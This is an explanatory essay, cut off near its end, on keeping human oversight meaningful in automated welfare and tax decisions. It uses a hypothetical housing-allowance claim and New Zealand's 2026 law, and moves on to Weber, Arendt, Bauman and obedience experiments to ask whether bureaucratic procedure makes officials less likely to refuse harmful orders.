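# Keeping human oversight meaningful in automated administrative decisions

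## How an automated administrative decision is made

In an automated administrative decision, software makes or largely determines a public authority's decision about a person or firm, whether or not an official signs it off. Common examples are decisions on benefits, tax assessments, student grants and traffic fines. Much of the software is old and ordinary. In the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

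In many authorities, an official must act before the software's output takes effect. This official is usually called a *human in the loop*. How much the official protects the citizen depends on where in the process something goes wrong and what the official can see and do at that point. A hypothetical claim illustrates the steps.

### One claim, from form to appeal

Joan Pell cleans at a school and earns 1,450 euros a month. Until March she also had an evening job that paid 620. She applies for a housing allowance, which the law grants to single tenants who earn less than 1,800 euros a month, so she qualifies. But her former employer never told the tax office that the evening job had ended.

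Pell applies online and enters 1,450 euros. At this step she could prevent the trouble by attaching the letter that ended her evening job, but the form has no field for past jobs and she has no reason to think of it.

The agency's software then looks her up in the tax office's payroll register and finds two employers and a total of 2,070 euros. The former employer could have prevented this by closing the record, and so could a check that holds back any claim where declared and recorded income disagree. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, uses this kind of conflict as an example of a case that welfare software should pass to a person. It also warns that software may never do so unless somebody builds in a mechanism for it. The designers at Pell's agency decided that the register overrides the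 claimant's declaration.

The software then applies the rule. Since 2,070 is more than 1,800, it marks the claim for rejection. The rule is right and the software applies it correctly, but the 2,070 figure is wrong. The designer who ranked the register above the claimant's own figure and the tester who never tried a claim with a job that had just ended could have prevented this error months earlier. The agency also runs a statistical model that scores claims for the risk of misreporting. The mismatch raises Pell's score, and a high score sends a claim to an official instead of straight to the printer.

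The official's screen shows a recommendation to reject, the total of 2,070 euros and a high-risk flag. It does not show that the last evening wage dates from March, though a better screen would. The official can still stop the error by opening the payroll record or telephoning Pell, but has forty claims to finish before lunch and approves the rejection without reading it. Approving machine outputs without considering them is called *rubber-stamping*. Human involvement is *meaningful* only when the person has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and actually considers the case. Even an attentive official may accept the recommendation because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

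Pell now receives a notice. If the agency includes the figure of 2,070 euros and names both employers, she will quickly spot the mistake. If it states only that her income exceeds the limit, she may conclude that she misread the rules. New Zealand's welfare ministry has a written standard on this point, which it updated in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) of 7 May. For decisions without substantial human involvement, the ministry must tell the person the outcome, who is accountable, how to challenge the decision and how automation produced it, but the last explanation need only be in general terms and so might omit a figure like Pell's 2,070 euros.

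Pell appeals, and a second official reads the letter that ended her evening job and grants the allowance. The official can do this only if the review may go beyond the software's step. A reviewer limited to checking whether the software had correctly compared 2,070 with 1,800 would have to confirm the rejection. The New Zealand standard requires reviewers to be human and to have the power to correct the decision and look beyond its automated part.

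Her success may not correct the record. Dutch agencies get much of their data from other bodies, mostly without checking that it is accurate, and they expect citizens to report mistakes. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a decision once it had been stored as a code, even after the agency had withdrawn it. They could only add a note saying that it was inaccurate. The next agency that consults the payroll register may still find Pell's second job listed there.

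### Rules, scores and text

Pell's claim passed through two kinds of software, and public offices are now starting to use a third. The three kinds differ in their inputs and outputs.

| System | Receives | Returns | In Pell's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | Fields with fixed meanings, such as income or age | A decision or an amount, identical for identical entries | Income above 1,800: reject |
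| Statistical risk model | Fields about the person, which it weighs by patterns from past cases | A score or a category | High risk of misreporting |
| Language model | Text, such as letters, file notes and an official's question | Text, such as a summary, a draft or a suggested outcome | A file summary, which may omit the letter about the evening job |

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems in more detail. It divides statistical models by whether experts can inspect what the model has learned, and treats language models that act on their own, for instance by querying databases, as a separate "agentic" type. Its examples show that the systems fail in different ways.

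People write the rules in rule-based software, so someone can in principle find a faulty one. Benefit platforms in Florida, Texas and California typically failed because programmers had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy while coding it. A correctly coded rule can also do damage in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, and so denies them to women on maternity leave.

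A risk model derives its weights from historical records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, so auditors can see which variables raise the score. They can't do this with neural networks and other complex methods, and have to test the model from outside. In both cases, the score describes outcomes typical of people with similar records and is not a finding about the person being assessed.

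Language models usually come from an outside company that trained them on general text, so the authority controls neither the training nor the data. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to guide business owners through regulations, gave the incorrect answer that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation of a recommendation, but the explanation may not match what actually produced the recommendation. Estonia is upgrading its state chatbot, Bürokratt, so that a language model can query government databases autonomously, though Rystrøm and colleagues describe such agentic systems as still at an early stage.

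### Where the human stands

Pell's first official worked on a single case before the decision took effect. A person monitoring many decisions at once would never open Pell's file, but might notice that rejections had doubled in the month when a large cleaning company stopped updating the payroll register. An auditor examines closed cases and has time to trace the error to its source, but by then Pell has gone months without the allowance.

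The EDPS adds the people who exercise judgement during design, but it regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because someone can still step in before harm occurs. Such oversight takes time on every case, so agencies use software to choose which cases officials review. In the Dutch child benefit scheme, officials saw claims that the system had tagged as a possible fraud risk, and claims with an international element for which the database held too little information. If Pell's risk score had been low, the same wrong rejection would have gone out with no official involved. Even when an official is involved, the EDPS treats the process as automated in effect if that person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

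### How discretion moved from the counter to the code

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. If the housing law does not define "income", someone must choose between last month's pay and an average over several months. A designer at Pell's agency made this choice once for everybody, whereas an official at a counter might make it case by case.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the standard account of this shift. It starts with street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for administration in which the officials who meet citizens decide individual cases. Dutch student grants once worked this way. Officials knew many of the students personally and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could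 award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down students he saw arriving by car.

Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s the computer proposed decisions and officials accepted or rejected them, which in practice meant pressing a button. Under a detailed new law of 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis called this stage a *screen-level bureaucracy*. From the late 1990s, students began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear as well. The result was a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which software decides cases and the people who design it have the discretion.

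Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign was missing. Afterwards, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in this, because software is not influenced by details such as whether someone came by car. They described the result as the high point of the rule-bound authority that the sociologist Max Weber had analysed. They also cited research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, which casts doubt on the idea that adding a human to a half-automated process combines the strengths of both.

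Designers still had discretion because they had to decide what vague terms meant, and nobody had clearly made them accountable for those decisions. In one case, an administrative court later rejected the interpretation of the student travel allowance that they had built into the system. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to examine how agencies translate statutes into code, and citizens to have access to the decision trees. They also proposed countering the software's rigidity with hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result would be clearly unjust.

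The 2002 article limits its account to large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Later research also found more discretion among front-line officials than the article suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that officials in such agencies keep some freedom of choice but that the technology hides it. An official who cannot change the rule can still influence the result by how they enter the facts.

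### New Zealand's 2026 law

New Zealand has widened the scope for system-level decisions by statute. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May 2026. The bill allows the Ministry of Social Development to approve an automated system to make "any decision" under specified provisions of welfare law, with appropriate safeguards. It received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech complained in *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* that there were no select committee hearings or public submissions. Parliament therefore gave the change little of the scrutiny that Bovens and Zouridis had in mind.

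The ministry began to use the new rules at once. A second New Zealand Gazette *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, announced automated reviews of the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit, which are paid to people who care for other people's children. The software continues the payment if the caregiver confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the caregiver does not respond by the deadline. Rules for children who turn 18 followed on 4 September, when the Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) took effect. The ministry planned for software to remove these children from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver shows that the child is still in education and financially dependent.

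The ministry's power to automate decisions is broader than the modest use it describes. *Modernising our processes*, a page from its benefits service, Work and Income, describes decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, rules out generative AI and promises that a person will carry out every review a client requests. Some files go to staff first, such as those of certain clients who have declared no changes for three years. But the ministry's own standard also sets conditions for automating *discretionary* decisions. In its disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development acknowledged that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

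### Override and refusal

People want human oversight for several reasons, and the New Zealand standard provides for most of them. One is to correct errors like the one in Pell's payroll record. Another is to adapt a rule to an unusual case, such as that of a tenant who exceeds the income limit for one month because an employer paid two months' wages together. A reviewer with permission to look beyond the automated step can correct errors and, where the law allows it, adapt the rule. Oversight should also ensure that someone is accountable, and the standard assigns that responsibility for each automated process to a named role, the "Business Owner".

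It has no provision for staff who think an approved process should not run at all. When monitoring reveals a problem, the ministry must correct it as soon as practicable or bring people back into the decision. Until the problem is corrected, the Business Owner may accept the risk and keep the process running. Allowing staff to refuse a process is a separate purpose of oversight, and it requires something other than the power to correct problems.

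In an *override*, an official replaces a single machine output that they think is wrong for the case at hand. If Pell's first official had opened the payroll record, noticed the date in March and entered 1,450 euros, that would have been an override. Pell would have received her allowance, and the rule, the software and the policy would not have changed.

*Refusal* means declining to carry out an instruction, rule or programme that the official judges unlawful or seriously harmful, even when the system works as designed. Suppose Pell's agency decides to suspend the allowance of every tenant who leaves a letter unanswered for ten days, and gives the same official a list of 3,000 names to release. The list is accurate, since none of the 3,000 replied, but the agency's own records show that some of them are in hospital. The official believes the agency must by law reach these patients before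 it stops their money, and so declines to release the list.

A clearer screen and ten more minutes per claim might well have saved Pell's allowance, but they would do little for the official with the list, who already understands the cases and objects to the order. A legal right to object to unlawful orders could protect that official. It would not have helped Pell, because her reviewer saw no order to object to and never learned that Pell's evening job had ended.

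## What Weber said about officials and obedience

The official who declines to release the list of 3,000 names is disobeying a superior. Scholars of public administration usually trace the case against such disobedience to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose account of bureaucracy still shapes their field. Two groups of his readers go beyond what he wrote. One concludes that bureaucratic procedure makes officials less able to refuse harmful orders, and the other finds in the same texts a reason to expect that good officials will resist.

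### The office in *Economy and Society*

Weber's best-known pages on bureaucracy are in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921 and 1922. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the model in those pages as an ideal type. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture that researchers compare with real offices, not a recommendation. Weber's model is not a finished theory either. Editors assembled the book from drafts, lecture notes and dictations he left behind, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Resisting illiberalism*.

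In Weber's model, rules give each office a fixed area of work and limit the commands it may issue. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from written files. A superior appoints them, and they specialise, train for the work, and do it full time for a salary and the prospect of a career. They are loyal to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal was loyal to a lord.

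An authority with the power to regulate a matter must also do so through general rules, not a separate command for each person. Weber contrasted this with older forms of rule, in which people depended on privileges and favours. The modern official decides "without regard for persons" and keeps love, hatred and other private feelings out of the work. Weber called such a bureaucracy "dehumanized" and added that people regard this as its special virtue.

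Weber wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as a machine does with non-mechanical production. He meant mainly that it is faster, more precise, more consistent and often cheaper. Elsewhere in the chapter he uses the image more bleakly. He describes the individual official as a cog in a mechanism that normally only the people at the top can start or stop, and he says the mechanism will readily work for anyone who gains control of it.

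Weber did not think that officials were automata. He described the idea of a judge as a machine that takes in files and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. People angrily rejected that idea, he wrote, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to it. The software that rejected Joan Pell's claim is closer to this imaginary judge than any office Weber knew. Outside the courts, he expected officials to have some creative freedom, as long as they had reasons that others could debate, whether they applied a rule or weighed ends against means. He acknowledged in a footnote that bureaucracy can get in the way of handling an individual case suitably.

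### The official's honour

Weber's famous statement about obedience comes from another text, his 1919 Munich lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, where he explained how officials differ from politicians. A politician takes sides, fights and answers personally for the result, while an official administers impartially. An official who thinks an order is wrong objects, but if the superior insists, carries it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought an official's honour lay in this ability, which he considered a form of moral discipline and self-denial without which the whole apparatus would collapse.

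In the lecture, Weber expected officials who disagreed with an order to object before obeying it. This formal objection to a superior is called *remonstration*, and German law has since made it a procedure for questioning whether an order is lawful. For Weber, an objection could change the superior's mind, but it did not entitle the official to refuse.

Bauer also quotes a phrase from the German text that the standard English translation omits. The official carries out the order *auf Verantwortung des Befehlenden*, on the responsibility of the person who gives it. Weber therefore did not think that responsibility disappeared inside the hierarchy. His arrangement depends on having a political leader who bears it and may not pass it on to anyone else.

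It is less clear what kinds of orders Weber had in mind. His word for a wrong order, *falsch*, suits a mistaken policy better than a crime, and the passage does not discuss orders that break the law. As Bauer explains, Weber feared that officials would rule and gave little thought to the danger that they would obey too readily. Germany under the Kaiser had a powerful bureaucracy and a weak parliament, and officials had taken posts that Weber thought belonged to politicians.

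The closing pages of *Politics as a Vocation* are hard to read as permission for officials to refuse orders, although some interpreters find more room there for an official's conscience. Weber discusses the *ethic of responsibility*, which requires people to answer for the consequences of what they do. He says he is moved by a person who feels that responsibility deeply and at some point declares, "Here I stand; I can do no other." But he is describing someone with a vocation for politics, and earlier in the lecture he gave officials the opposite principle of responsibility.

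Later writers have often made Weber's official more passive and innocent than he appears in the lecture. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe officials as entering Weber's "iron cage", where they become predictable and put professional morality above their own, and in exchange carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Weber used the phrase behind "iron cage" in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, where he was writing about the modern economy. The idea of an exchange owes more to Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge, who wrote in 2006 about a "public service bargain" between officials and the state. Weber made the superior answerable for the order, but he did not say that this cleared the official morally.

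### From the civil servant's honour to "administrative evil"

The Holocaust made the question of obedience more serious. Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, had run the department that organised the deportation of Jews to ghettos and death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he said he had followed orders. The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended the trial and, in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), described him as a diligent careerist who spoke in official clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view. She called this the "banality of evil".

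Arendt suggested that bureaucracy may by its nature turn people into cogs, but she insisted that a court must treat each cog as a human being again and judge what that person did. Bauer reads her as denying officials the "moral alibi" of having merely played a role.

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman quoted Weber's passage on the civil servant's honour and argued that it replaces moral responsibility with discipline. In his view, the Holocaust needed modern administration as well as hatred. Guy Adams and Danny Balfour extended the argument to democracies in *Unmasking Administrative Evil* (1998). They used the term *administrative evil* for serious harm that people do in their ordinary professional roles without recognising that they are doing wrong. One of their cases is the German rocket engineers whose wartime programme used slave labour and who later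 worked for the American space programme. More recent writers have applied the term to artificial intelligence.

These authors describe several mechanisms, which can all operate in an office far less sinister than Eichmann's. The list of 3,000 tenants shows how.

The agency first divides the task. One employee posts the letters, another records the replies, a third compiles the list of people who did not answer, and a fourth releases it. Neither posting a letter nor recording a reply harms anyone, and no one in the chain has to meet a patient who comes home from hospital owing two months' rent. Bauman argued that moral inhibitions weaken as the distance between an action and its victim grows, and a long chain of small tasks creates that distance. The employee who compiles the list may not know what happens to it. The one who releases it knows, but can reason that all the real decisions came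 earlier.

Technical language then changes what the staff discuss. The people on the list become "non-responders", described only by their failure to complete a step. Staff can discuss the non-response rate for an hour without mentioning a hospital. Arendt described an extreme version in the "language rules" of the Nazi offices, where deportation was "evacuation" and murder was "special treatment". Adams and Balfour wrote about *moral inversion*, in which people come to see a harmful programme as good. Staff at the housing agency might come to see cutting off patients as "protecting public money".

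Someone who does feel uneasy can hold a superior responsible. The employee points to the manager who approved the list, and the manager to the director who set the ten-day deadline. The director points to the minister, who wanted savings, and the minister to the experts who said the plan was lawful. In Weber's account, a leader ultimately accepts the responsibility. Bauman thought that in practice nobody may accept it, and called such responsibility "free-floating". According to Arendt, Eichmann said that he had felt free of guilt after the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where senior ministry officials endorsed the plan for genocide.

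Finally, the agency judges its work by whether it followed procedure. It counts the operation as a success because the letters went out on time, ten days passed, and the list matches the records. Bauman described this as replacing moral responsibility with technical responsibility, under which a good official performs the task well, whatever its purpose. No step in the process requires anyone to decide whether the patients should lose their allowance.

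This explanation is plausible, but the researchers who developed it began with catastrophes and looked for bureaucratic features in them. The same features exist in offices that pay pensions every month and harm nobody. Historical cases chosen this way can show how procedure might contribute to harm, but not how often it does, or whether officials with fewer rules would have behaved better.

### Impersonality as a protection

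Paul du Gay, a sociologist of organisations, replied to Bauman in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). He argues that Weber described an ethic that belongs to the office, and that Bauman mistook it for the absence of ethics. Officials have to learn to follow procedure, accept their place in the hierarchy and set aside their own moral enthusiasms, and du Gay regards this as a moral achievement. An official who despises an applicant's religion and still pays the full benefit on time has done something difficult, and the applicant is safer for it.

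The old Dutch student grants office shows why Weber defends obedience. Its officials had plenty of contact with the people they judged, which on Bauman's account should have strengthened their moral sense. Perhaps it did, but it also let them give a girl less money because she could sew. Asking officials to follow their consciences has the same drawback, since it could lead a registrar to refuse to marry two men as well as lead one to refuse to enforce a cruel rule.

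Du Gay also denies that Nazi Germany shows what bureaucracy leads to. The regime wanted officials who believed in its leader and its racial doctrine, so it attacked the impartial ethos that Weber described. Historians of the Reich labour ministry partly support him. Nützenadel recounts in *Bureaucracy, Work and Violence* that the ministry had dismissed its Jewish employees by 1933, and that after a civil service law of 1937, party loyalty became a central condition for appointment and promotion.

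But the same history makes it hard to blame only the party's newcomers. Until at least 1938 professional ability mattered more than Nazi conviction in the ministry's appointments, and well under a fifth of the staff belonged to the party. Officials kept following legal norms and administrative procedures until the end of the regime. Depriving Jews of their future pension rights therefore required extensive changes to welfare law, which made the theft considerably more laborious but did not prevent it.

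Economists often use Weber more optimistically. Heldring (2025) describes their reasoning in *The Cost of State-Building*, a working paper that tests the idea against deportations from German towns. On this view, a strong bureaucracy restrains politicians because officials who believe in its mission work less hard when a government abandons that mission. They may also care about the citizens they serve. If an order is illegal, impartial officials should deliberately work slowly or refuse, which Heldring treats as part of the "Weberian" definition of a successful bureaucracy.

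The economists' view has some basis in *Economy and Society*, although Weber never told officials to stall. In his account of legal authority, rules limit what each authority may command, and officials owe their loyalty to an impersonal order, not to the superior as a person. Weber concluded that people owe a superior obedience only within the powers that the legal order has given that superior. An unlawful command falls outside those powers. The official with the list of 3,000 names could therefore claim to follow Weber, since she believes the law requires the agency to reach the hospital patients before it stops their money.

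Her argument depends on the legal duty to reach the patients. If parliament removes that duty, the order becomes lawful and she loses her ground for refusing, although the harm is the same. Heldring notes that the Nazis worked hard to legalise their repression inside Germany before they carried it out, and leaves open whether officials would have acted differently if the orders had been illegal.

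### The dispute over Eichmann

Many historians now think that Arendt misjudged Eichmann. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), portrayed an ambitious organiser who came to embrace genocide. Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, published in German in 2011. She studied papers and recordings from Argentina, where Eichmann had talked at length in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Among sympathisers, Eichmann said that he had been no ordinary recipient of orders and had taken part in the thinking. He regretted that the killing had not been complete. At his trial in Jerusalem, where he faced the death penalty, he had a strong motive to present himself as a clerk who followed orders.

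Arendt's book already contained some evidence that Eichmann showed initiative. She reported that late in the war he resisted attempts by his superior, Heinrich Himmler, to wind down the killing, because he took Hitler's will to be the law. Weber's rule doesn't describe this kind of obedience, since an official who followed it would have stated his objection to Himmler and then stopped the deportations.

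The historian Christopher Browning thinks that the banality of evil fits many perpetrators, but not Eichmann. He thinks Eichmann deceived Arendt partly because so many people really were what he pretended to be. If Browning is right, historians have corrected Arendt's account of Eichmann without refuting her theory, but the theory then needs evidence about those other people.

Some of that evidence counts against it. Nützenadel summarises the historian Michael Wildt's research on labour officials in occupied Poland and Lithuania, who decided which people in the Jewish ghettos counted as fit for work. The officials generally knew that lives depended on the classification, and in certain cases staff tried to save people. Wildt concludes that the officials had options and that becoming an accomplice was a personal decision. Long chains of tasks and technical language explain little about the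 conduct of people who understood the consequences and could have acted differently.

Defendants also helped to create the picture of the harmless administrator. At the Nuremberg trials, senior officials of the labour ministry played down its part in forced labour, and the ministry came to be seen as having done only minor administrative work. Its leading officials escaped prosecution, and most soon resumed professional careers in West Germany. In 1978 the historian Jane Caplan identified a related defence among former ministry leaders, who presented the traditional civil service as the law-abiding part of the Nazi state. Her finding complicates both Bauman's argument, which can make such men look more thoughtless than they were, and du Gay's, which can make their institutions look more innocent than they were.

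### Bauer's argument for Hegel

Bauer asks what an official should do when an elected government uses its authority to dismantle constitutional democracy. Weber held that an official may warn the minister but must then obey, though he may criticise the government outside work as a private citizen. Bauer finds very little in Weber's account that could justify refusing to obey while in office, and argues that neutrality can make officials accomplices.

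Bauer turns to G. W. F. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821), which describes officials as a "universal class" trained to serve the public as a whole against private and partisan interests. Officials, much like judges, need practical judgement to apply a general law to a particular case, so moral judgement is part of their job. Bauer concludes, as Hegel did not, that officials who resist are still performing their role if rulers turn the state into the instrument of a faction. They can resist together, as members of a profession, without having to rely on each individual's conscience.

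Bauer acknowledges that Hegel assumed a rational state and had no theory of resistance, and that both liberals and authoritarians have used his praise of the state. Bauer therefore wants resistance to stay within constitutional law, be proportionate and be open to scrutiny afterwards. These conditions limit the damage a mistaken official can do, but they do not settle who decides that the government has become a faction, and voters cannot remove a civil servant who decides wrongly. In 1941 the political scientist Herman Finer defended strict obedience to elected superiors in a debate with Carl Friedrich, who put more trust in professional standards. Bauer sides broadly with Friedrich but has no full answer to Finer.

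His reading of the 1919 lecture is convincing, but the limits on authority in *Economy and Society* give officials somewhat more support against unlawful orders than he allows. He acknowledges that some interpreters see room for resistance when an order violates fundamental law, but calls that room narrow. Weber's account fails more clearly when an order is lawful but seriously harmful. Hegel may help there if the constitution itself is under attack, but he would be less useful to an official facing a harsh but valid rule about unanswered letters.

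### Three claims that evidence can test

Interpreting Weber cannot settle whether procedure makes officials less likely to refuse orders, because that is a question about behaviour. The dispute involves three claims about how procedure might have this effect, and any of them could be true without the others.

Procedures that divide tasks and use technical labels may keep officials from *noticing* harm. If so, employees who see the word "hospital" beside a tenant's name should object more often than colleagues who see only a reference number. More information would then help officials both override a single faulty output and refuse a harmful programme.

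It may also keep officials from *feeling responsible* for a harm they have noticed. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same facts about the patients and varying who gives the order, who signs it and how many people take part. If people object less often when a superior accepts responsibility, even though they can still describe the harm, then the problem is not a lack of information, so a better screen will not solve it.

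Or officials may see the harm and feel responsible for it, but be unable to *stop* it. Weber compared the official to a cog that cannot halt the machine. To study this, researchers would have to track what happens after an official objects, because a refusal does little for the tenants if a colleague releases the list the same afternoon.

A fair test would compare offices with more procedure to offices with less, since each effect could also be the opposite. A written file may show that a tenant is in hospital, a required signature may make one person feel responsible, and a rule requiring a legal basis may delay the order until somebody finds one.

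## Does procedure make officials less likely to refuse?

Researchers can answer only part of this question. In experiments, people carry out harmful orders far more often than they expect to, and German records suggest that towns with well-organised administrations deported more of their Jewish residents. But researchers have rarely compared people working under more and less procedure when the orders and everything else were the same.

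An official may carry out a harmful order for different reasons. The official with the list of 3,000 tenants might release it because her manager told her to (*authority*), because she believes the suspensions protect honest claimants (*ideology*), or because she has released a list every Friday for six years and no longer thinks about what it does (*routine*). The agency's *capacity* also matters, whatever her reason, because an office with accurate records can stop more payments in an afternoon than one that often loses files.

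Weber's idea of discipline combines authority with routine. Brigaglia (2026) explains in *Obedience and control* that Weber meant the exact execution of orders by people who suspend all criticism of them and concentrate on completing the task. Brigaglia calls this a partial automation of obedience. In *Breaking the Chain of Command*, a thesis on soldiers who disobey illegal orders, Whitehead (2021) treats the routinisation of violence as a separate process. An experiment that changes only who gives the order does not test the effect of routinisation.

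### An order to disturb a job applicant

The best-known experiments on obedience took place at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) had an experimenter order volunteers to punish another man's mistakes with electric shocks, using 30 switches labelled from slight shock to severe danger. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes Milgram's explanation that people under a legitimate authority enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the person giving the orders but not for what they do under those orders.

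Giving electric shocks has little in common with office work, so Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986), in *Administrative Obedience*, designed an experiment at Utrecht around a kind of harm they considered typical of modern societies. An actor played a job applicant taking a test that would decide whether he was hired. An experimenter told each participant to disturb him and make him nervous during the test, as part of a research project, and participants did this with scripted remarks. The applicant failed and stayed unemployed, apparently because of what the participants had done. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), which reports a later experiment modelled on this one, describes 15 increasingly hostile comments that participants had to make as the victim failed one trial after another.

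More than 90% of participants carried out the orders, a higher rate than in Milgram's comparable experiment. They thought the orders were unfair and disliked the task, so ignorance of the harm cannot explain why most of them obeyed.

In the Utrecht experiments, compliance fell when the experimenter was absent and when two fellow participants rebelled. Meeus and Raaijmakers describe these reductions as comparable to Milgram's. In his experiments, about a fifth of the volunteers went to the last switch when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only four out of 40 did so when two apparent volunteers beside them refused. The Utrecht participants still had the same task, which was to disturb an applicant during a test. Their compliance depended on whether a superior was present and whether anyone else had refused, which gives little reason to think that following a script had in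 itself made people unable to stop.

The 90% figure also depends on the setting. When Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used the Utrecht design with a victim who appeared to be another participant, only 30% made every comment. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often officials in a benefits agency would obey.

Experiments with a comparison group give a better idea of the order's own effect. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) asked participants to shred insects in a coffee grinder that the researchers had secretly altered. The experimenter ordered some participants to do this and reminded others that they were free to choose. Anyone who resisted heard several prompts to continue. Participants were more willing to kill the insects when ordered to.

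People sometimes harm others without being ordered to. In an experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, reported by the British Psychological Society, participants earned five cents for each shock they gave another person. They gave an average of 30 shocks in 60 trials when instructed to, and 23 in 60 when free to choose. Obedience rates can therefore overstate the effect of authority unless they are compared with what people do when free to choose.

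The person giving the orders in these studies is usually a scientist, who is in charge and seems to be an expert. Blass showed 35 students part of a film of Milgram's experiment and asked them to rank six explanations for a volunteer's obedience. They ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders almost equally high. A benefits manager has a legal right to instruct staff but may know less about the tenants than they do, so laboratory results may overstate a manager's influence. They may also understate it, because an official who refuses has to face the same manager the next day, while laboratory volunteers can leave after an hour.

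### Passing an order on

Psychologists have tested Bauman's claim about divided tasks more directly than most of his other claims. In one of Milgram's variants, the volunteer only gave the word test while someone else pressed the switches, and 37 out of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. They could hear the same protests as the person at the switch, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain why more of them continued than when volunteers pressed the switches themselves.

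Kilham and Mann (1974), working in Australia, divided the task differently. "Transmitters" passed on the experimenter's orders, and "executants" pressed the switches. Of the 50 executants, 28% went to the end (40% of men and 16% of women). Blass found the overall rate to be the lowest for any standard version of the experiment. Transmitters obeyed more often than executants, which is consistent with Bauman's account.

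However, executants were further from the authority as well as closer to the victim, and either could have made them less obedient. They believed another participant was giving them orders, whereas transmitters took orders from the experimenter. At the housing agency, the employee who forwards the director's instruction might find it easier to comply than the one who releases the list, but we can't tell from the study whether this is because the first has less to do with the tenants or more to do with the director.

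A larger set of results supports the idea that distance affects obedience. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 volunteers, 43.6% of whom went to the maximum shock. The researchers found eight factors that affected obedience, including how indirect the volunteer's link to the victim was, how far apart the two were, and how far the volunteer was from the experimenter. According to their account for Social Science Space, volunteers refused more often when the victim was close by, when they knew him well, and when they had a direct link to him.

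Knowing about this research may not help people in a position to give orders. In an unpublished 1982 study by Shelton, which Blass describes, 24 participants read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answered questions about it. They then supervised a "teacher" who was supposed to shock a learner. The teacher, an actor, became anxious and angry, was close to tears, and pleaded with them to stop. Still, 22 of the 24 kept ordering the teacher to increase the shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. They seem not to have connected what they were doing with the experiment they had just read about. The study is small, but it suggests that a training course on obedience would be a weak safeguard for managers.

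### Reporting without refusing

Most obedience experiments let participants only continue or stop, but an official may also be able to report an order to someone else. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) added this option in *To defy or not to defy*, a study of 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam.

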